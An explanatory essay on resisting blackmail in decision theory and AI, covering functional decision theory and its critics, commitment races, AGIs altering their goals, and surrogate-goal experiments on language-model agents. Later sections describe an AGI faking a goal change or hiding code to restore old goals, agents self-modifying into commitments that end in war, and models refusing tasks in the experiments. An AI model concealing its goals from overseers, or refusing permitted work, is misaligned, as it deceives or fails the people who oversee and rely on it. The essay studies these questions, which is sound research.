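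## Resisting threats without becoming irrational, in decision theory and AI

The father takes a drug because a sane man would probably open the safe after seeing a child die. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that a rational agent can resist blackmail without first making itself irrational. On their theory (FDT), refusing to pay can be rational even after the agent has received the threat. They name Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among the theory's forerunners.

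### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares use a case from an earlier paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it online, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it, and it will stop only if the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She can predict perfectly whether he would pay, and she starts the program only if she predicts that he would. He then learns by letter that it is running.

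This is a threat in Parfit's sense, since publication would hurt both the blackmailer and the victim. Unlike the robber, the blackmailer has already bound herself to publish, so the victim cannot hope that she will relent.

A victim who follows causal decision theory compares what his possible acts would cause from now on. The program is running whatever he does. Paying will cost him $1,000 and refusing will cost him $1,000,000, so he pays. The blackmailer started the program because she could foresee this reasoning. If the victim had seen the danger in time, he would gladly have paid a fee to bind himself to refuse, much as the father binds himself by taking the drug, but once the letter has arrived he has no reason to refuse under causal decision theory.

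An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if his decision procedure gave one answer or the other. The blackmailer made her prediction by modelling that procedure, so its answer appears in both his choice and her earlier prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators that don't affect each other but, if both work, give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. It would be a mistake to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same.

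If the victim's procedure is to pay, the blackmailer will have predicted this and started the program, and he loses $1,000. If his procedure is to refuse, she will have predicted that and left the program alone, and he loses nothing. He therefore refuses. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, so she never sends him a letter.

### When the blackmailer makes a mistake

A blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never threaten someone who would refuse to pay, so the harder case is a fallible one who does. Suppose she wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability 0.0009. A refuser then loses $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), while someone who pays always loses $1,000. FDT implies that the agent should refuse even if he is holding the letter and knows that she has misjudged him, although he will then lose $1,000,000 that he could have saved by paying $1,000.

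FDT implies that he should pay if the error rate is above the break-even point of 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent pays if the rate is 0.011%, but a refuser would then lose only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, which makes the average loss $1,100.

They also assume that everyone who would pay gets a letter. Without this assumption, refusing is better only if

(chance that a refuser gets a letter) × $1,000,000 < (chance that a payer gets a letter) × $1,000.

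If the blackmailer wrote to only half of those who would pay, refusing would be better only if her error rate was below 0.05%. If she wrote to people at random, those who would pay and those who would refuse would be equally likely to get a letter, and FDT would imply that her victims should pay. FDT therefore does not make people threat-ignorers, who refuse whatever the odds.

Parfit's slave is in a similar position when the bomber forgetfully demands the coconut. Parfit thinks that refusing is irrational, even though it wasn't irrational to become a threat-ignorer. Under functional decision theory, refusing is still rational because the calculation that supported it beforehand still applies.

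An agent who follows FDT might make an exception for genuine lapses of memory, since a threat the bomber makes because he has forgotten does not depend on how the slave would respond. But this exception would give the bomber a reason to make himself forgetful, just as the father makes himself irrational.

### Whether a good policy makes each act rational

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, imagines in *On Functional Decision Theory* someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain he will never face a similar choice again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. People who refuse such threats may rarely receive them, but this victim has already received one and cannot change that.

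Schwarz accepts that it can be better to be someone who would refuse to pay when threatened. He calls it standard lore in decision theory that irrational people do better in some situations, and Parfit thinks the same about the father. Once people have received a threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse, but refusers may do better across the whole population because fewer of them are threatened. An engineer designing an agent would care about how refusers do across the population, but Schwarz does not think this determines what the agent should do when a threat arrives.

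William MacAskill (2019) makes a similar objection with a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected him to take the right box, and she has left a note saying so. If she had expected him to take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. FDT implies that he should take the left box, because people who would do so almost always find it safe and save $100. MacAskill thinks no plausible theory can imply that someone should choose an option he knows is worse.

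MacAskill also distinguishes judging acts from judging characters, rules or ways of making decisions. The best rule for someone to follow may sometimes lead them to act wrongly. Parfit had used the same distinction to argue against Gauthier.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some of their conclusions seem odd, but reply that someone who would pay when the letter arrives is the kind of person who gets letters. They add that an agent who follows FDT doesn't want to switch to causal decision theory when he gets a letter, whereas a causal decision theorist would pay in advance to bind himself to refuse. FDT therefore avoids an awkward implication of S that Parfit defended, that people should sometimes make themselves irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares claim this only for "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what agents would do and not on which theory they follow. If someone punished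 people for following FDT, it could be rational to abandon it.

Some defenders of FDT go further and argue that a victim who is reading the letter may only be part of the blackmailer's prediction, in which case his refusal could prevent her from sending a real letter. When a reader quoted this argument in the comments on Schwarz's review, Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real. The argument also seems weak against MacAskill's example, where the predictor has already made her mistake and the man knows it.

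Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict about blackmail from neutral premises. But FDT also has a technical problem, because its agents must suppose that a mathematical function gives an answer it does not give, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to make sense of this supposition.

FDT also has limited use against ordinary criminals. MacAskill points out that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning and might simply know that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. FDT appears to treat this as a mere correlation, which gives the agent no reason to act differently. Many blackmailers presumably rely on this sort of evidence, and FDT may imply that people should pay them.

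The robber knows even less about how the father reasons. If the father were sane and followed FDT, the robber could not know that he would refuse, and might still kill the first child to find out. The drug works because the robber can see its effects.

### When both sides can commit

In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer responds to what she predicts. If she instead started the program against everyone, whatever she predicted, refusing would no longer prevent the threat, so an agent who follows FDT and knows this would pay. This gives blackmailers a reason to become people who ignore predictions, and gives their victims a reason to refuse even then.

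Parfit considers this kind of contest in an appendix called "A World Without Deception". He imagines that everyone is transparent and never self-denying. The first person to become a threat-fulfiller can gain a great deal at the expense of others. A threat-ignorer can only avoid losing to threat-fulfillers, so he never ends up better off than he was before anyone changed. As more people learn to ignore threats, being a threat-fulfiller becomes less useful. Once everyone ignores them, it is useless and dangerous, because a threat-fulfiller might foolishly make a threat and carry it out.

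Parfit concluded that, whatever others do, each person would probably do better to become both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, but that everyone might be worse off if they all did so. Everyone would gain if they all became trustworthy, because people could then make agreements that create new benefits.

Some people might gain from becoming threat-fulfillers, even in self-defence. The strong can exploit the weak with warnings, since they may lose nothing by harming the weak. If the weak had weapons that could destroy both sides, they could protect themselves by making believable threats. Parfit suggested that this may be partly why General Gallois welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons. But the weak would lose this protection if the strong became threat-ignorers.

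Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that such incentives could push agents into binding themselves too early. He describes agents who care only about the consequences of their acts, and not about how a situation arose, as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and yield to any threat they believe. Whichever of them commits first can therefore control the other. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out his steering wheel wins. If both do it at once, they crash.

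An agent counts as first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. Both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each fears what the other will do in the meantime.

Kokotajlo describes two artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's. Before they meet, both alter themselves so that they will heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, their different ideas of a fair share lock them into war.

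Kokotajlo argues that even agents this intelligent might not foresee the danger, because they might have to commit before they had thought enough to see it. He also thinks that AI systems could bind themselves far more easily than people can, by changing their own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she could not commit herself to doing it. But he is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

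Functional decision theory (FDT) does not clearly solve the commitment races problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow FDT need no binding commitments, because they already act as they would have committed to act. Kokotajlo argues that adopting such a policy is like making many commitments at once, so an agent with limited time must still decide how much to learn before adopting one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay from April 2025, proposed that an AI could protect itself by committing before it simulated its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

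### AI systems that change their own goals

An AI might also resist blackmail by changing what it wants. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AGI could publicly change its goals so that it would consider giving in to blackmail extremely bad. Blackmailers who believed this would leave it alone. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues question it because an AGI would need to be intelligent to see the advantage of changing its goals.

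They give three conditions under which an AGI would be likely to make such a change. It must expect the change to advance its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to at least partly observe its goals. Like the father, the AGI changes itself in a way the threatener can see.

Unlike the father, the AGI would still be able to reason. Refusing would be the best way to achieve its new goals, so even causal decision theory would support refusing. Schwarz likewise argues that a person proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer can rationally refuse. But if a blackmailer makes a mistake, the refusal may be disastrous by the agent's original goals, as it is for the slave with the coconut. The new goals may also last, whereas the father's drug wears off.

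Miller and colleagues also point out that blackmail is hard to define. Someone who will not accept less than $80 of a $100 pot seems close to a blackmailer, but someone who asks for $50 does not, and neither does a barista who wants $3.95 for a latte. An AGI with too broad a definition might treat ordinary bargaining as blackmail and end up in the kind of war that Kokotajlo describes.

Pretending to change would be even better for the AGI, if others believed it. The AGI might even change its goals sincerely but hide a program in its code that would later restore the old ones. Others would therefore want evidence that is hard to fake, as the robber does when he tortures the father.

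Miller and colleagues mention another trick, which redirects hostility instead of resisting it. An AGI that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips and let everyone know. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann proposed a related idea in 2017. An AI's owner gives it a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from anything the owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market.

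Bob could prepare for this by making his agent care just as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is equally likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob loses nothing.

A surrogate goal protects Bob from the harm but not from extortion, since his agent may still give in, while the father's drug protects his gold as well as his children. But a surrogate goal does not make the threatener worse off, so Alice has less reason to counter it with commitments of her own. It would be of little use to the father, who could hardly make himself care about his furniture as much as about his children.

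Alice must believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both work equally well. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could hurt him if Alice did not understand the arrangement and made an ordinary threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 generated and the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers wanted the model to give in to the surrogate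 threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers wrote their instructions to prevent this, so the experiment is a poor guide to how models normally respond to threats.

They compared four methods:

- A plain prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
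- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- Three-step prompting asked a model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step was a separate conversation, so the model did not know in the last step that the original threat was harmless.
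- A variant of three-step prompting used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning came closest to the aim, three-step prompting was a close second, and the plain prompt did much worse. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so only 55 of its 101 scenarios had usable three-step results.

The researchers also checked for side effects when there was no threat. For example, an agent with this surrogate goal should not start campaigning against an art installation in which someone burns banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios about burning money without a threat, three-step prompting changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The plain prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 when they did not.

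The plain prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but it answered much less often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. The other methods had little or no effect on the ability tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour three-step prompting overall because it caused the fewest side effects.

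The results appeared in April 2026, two years after the researchers had done the fine-tuning, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are far weaker than current models. A more important limitation is that the threats were only written scenarios, so no person or AI had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which threat to make. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat the two threats alike, but not that a real threatener would choose the harmless one.

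The models also had only two options, giving in or refusing. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.
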